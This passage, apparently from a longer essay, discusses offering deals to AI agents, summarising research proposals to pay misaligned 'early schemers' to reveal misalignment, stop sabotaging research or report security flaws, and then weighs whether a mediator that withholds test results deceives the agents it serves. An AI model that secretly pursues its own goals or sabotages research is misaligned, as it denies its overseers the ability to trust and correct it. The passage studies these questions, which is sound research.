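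At run time, a payment to the owner should matter to an agent that serves the owner, and a larger computing budget should matter to an agent that needs it for its task. If the agent has goals of its own, the mediator must offer something that serves them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest version of such a deal as a carefully worded prompt that offers a reward, such as money or computing time for the AI's favourite tasks, in exchange for something that people can verify.

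In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking control. They suggest paying such an AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or report security flaws. The money would go to a foundation that acts for the AI, since an AI can't own property or sue. Most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

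They see credibility as the main obstacle. The AI may know that its developers train models on invented facts, which would give it reason to doubt any offer. It may also forget the negotiation, while the developers remember everything it revealed. A higher offer can compensate for doubt, but an implausibly high one may increase it.

A later reply, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, considers the credibility problem easier to solve than this suggests. It recommends deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that the AI can verify and nobody can take back. It also argues that a simple deal doesn't require the AI to have stable, unified goals, only to behave better when it gets an offer and to respond to whether people keep their word.

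The reply gives more weight to other problems. Some AIs might want things that only their developer can provide, such as reward in training, so anyone else would have little to offer them. If an AI's wants are very easy to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy them only in exchange for its help, and once the developer satisfies them unconditionally, nothing is left to bargain with. An AI may also act on different goals in different contexts, so an agreement made in one conversation may not hold in the next.

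These arguments suggest that a mediator should start with small, immediate payments for actions it can see, like the bonuses in the investment example, rather than with insurance, which the agents may never see paid out. The methods for learning an agent's payoffs by paying it cannot show whether an AI values the payment, because they assume that each unit of payment adds one unit of payoff.

### Whether withholding information is dishonest

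A mediator can mislead an agent without telling it anything false. Suppose the platform always has time for ten tests but shows the agents only a single pass. To carry out the 80% policy, it would use a test that passes every good project and about 10% of bad ones. An agent that assumed the platform had run only one test would put the chance that the project is good at about 0.87. But with ten tests, the platform gets at least one pass for two-thirds of the bad projects, so the true chance is 0.5.

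The usual defence is that a published policy deceives no one who understands it. An agent that knows about the ten tests arrives at 0.5, and its beliefs are correct on average. It also can't do worse on average than with no information, since it can ignore the message. In the central bank example, the firm expects a profit of 1/4 with or without the leader's best report. In the investment example, the two owners expect 0 whether the platform uses the 80% policy or sends no message.

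One objection is that silence is the wrong comparison, because the owners would each expect 0.4 if the platform told them what it knew, and they may think a platform they rely on owes them that information. The strength of this objection depends on whose information it is. A market operator that hides a buyer's highest price from the seller is protecting the buyer, but the investment platform hides bad projects to earn fees.

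Withholding information can also damage trust that the mediator needs for other purposes. An agent that discovers the mediator hid failed tests has reason to doubt its next promise of payment or safety warning. Invented facts cause a similar problem by giving AIs reason to doubt offers, and the later reply on deals suggests honesty policies as a partial remedy.

The defence also requires agents to understand the policy. Publishing it isn't enough if a language model doesn't account for how the evidence it sees was selected, or if the model's owner never sees the terms. The defence also fails if the mediator swaps the meanings of its signals halfway through to exploit agents that learn from past averages, because the mediator gains from this only while the agents misunderstand the scheme.
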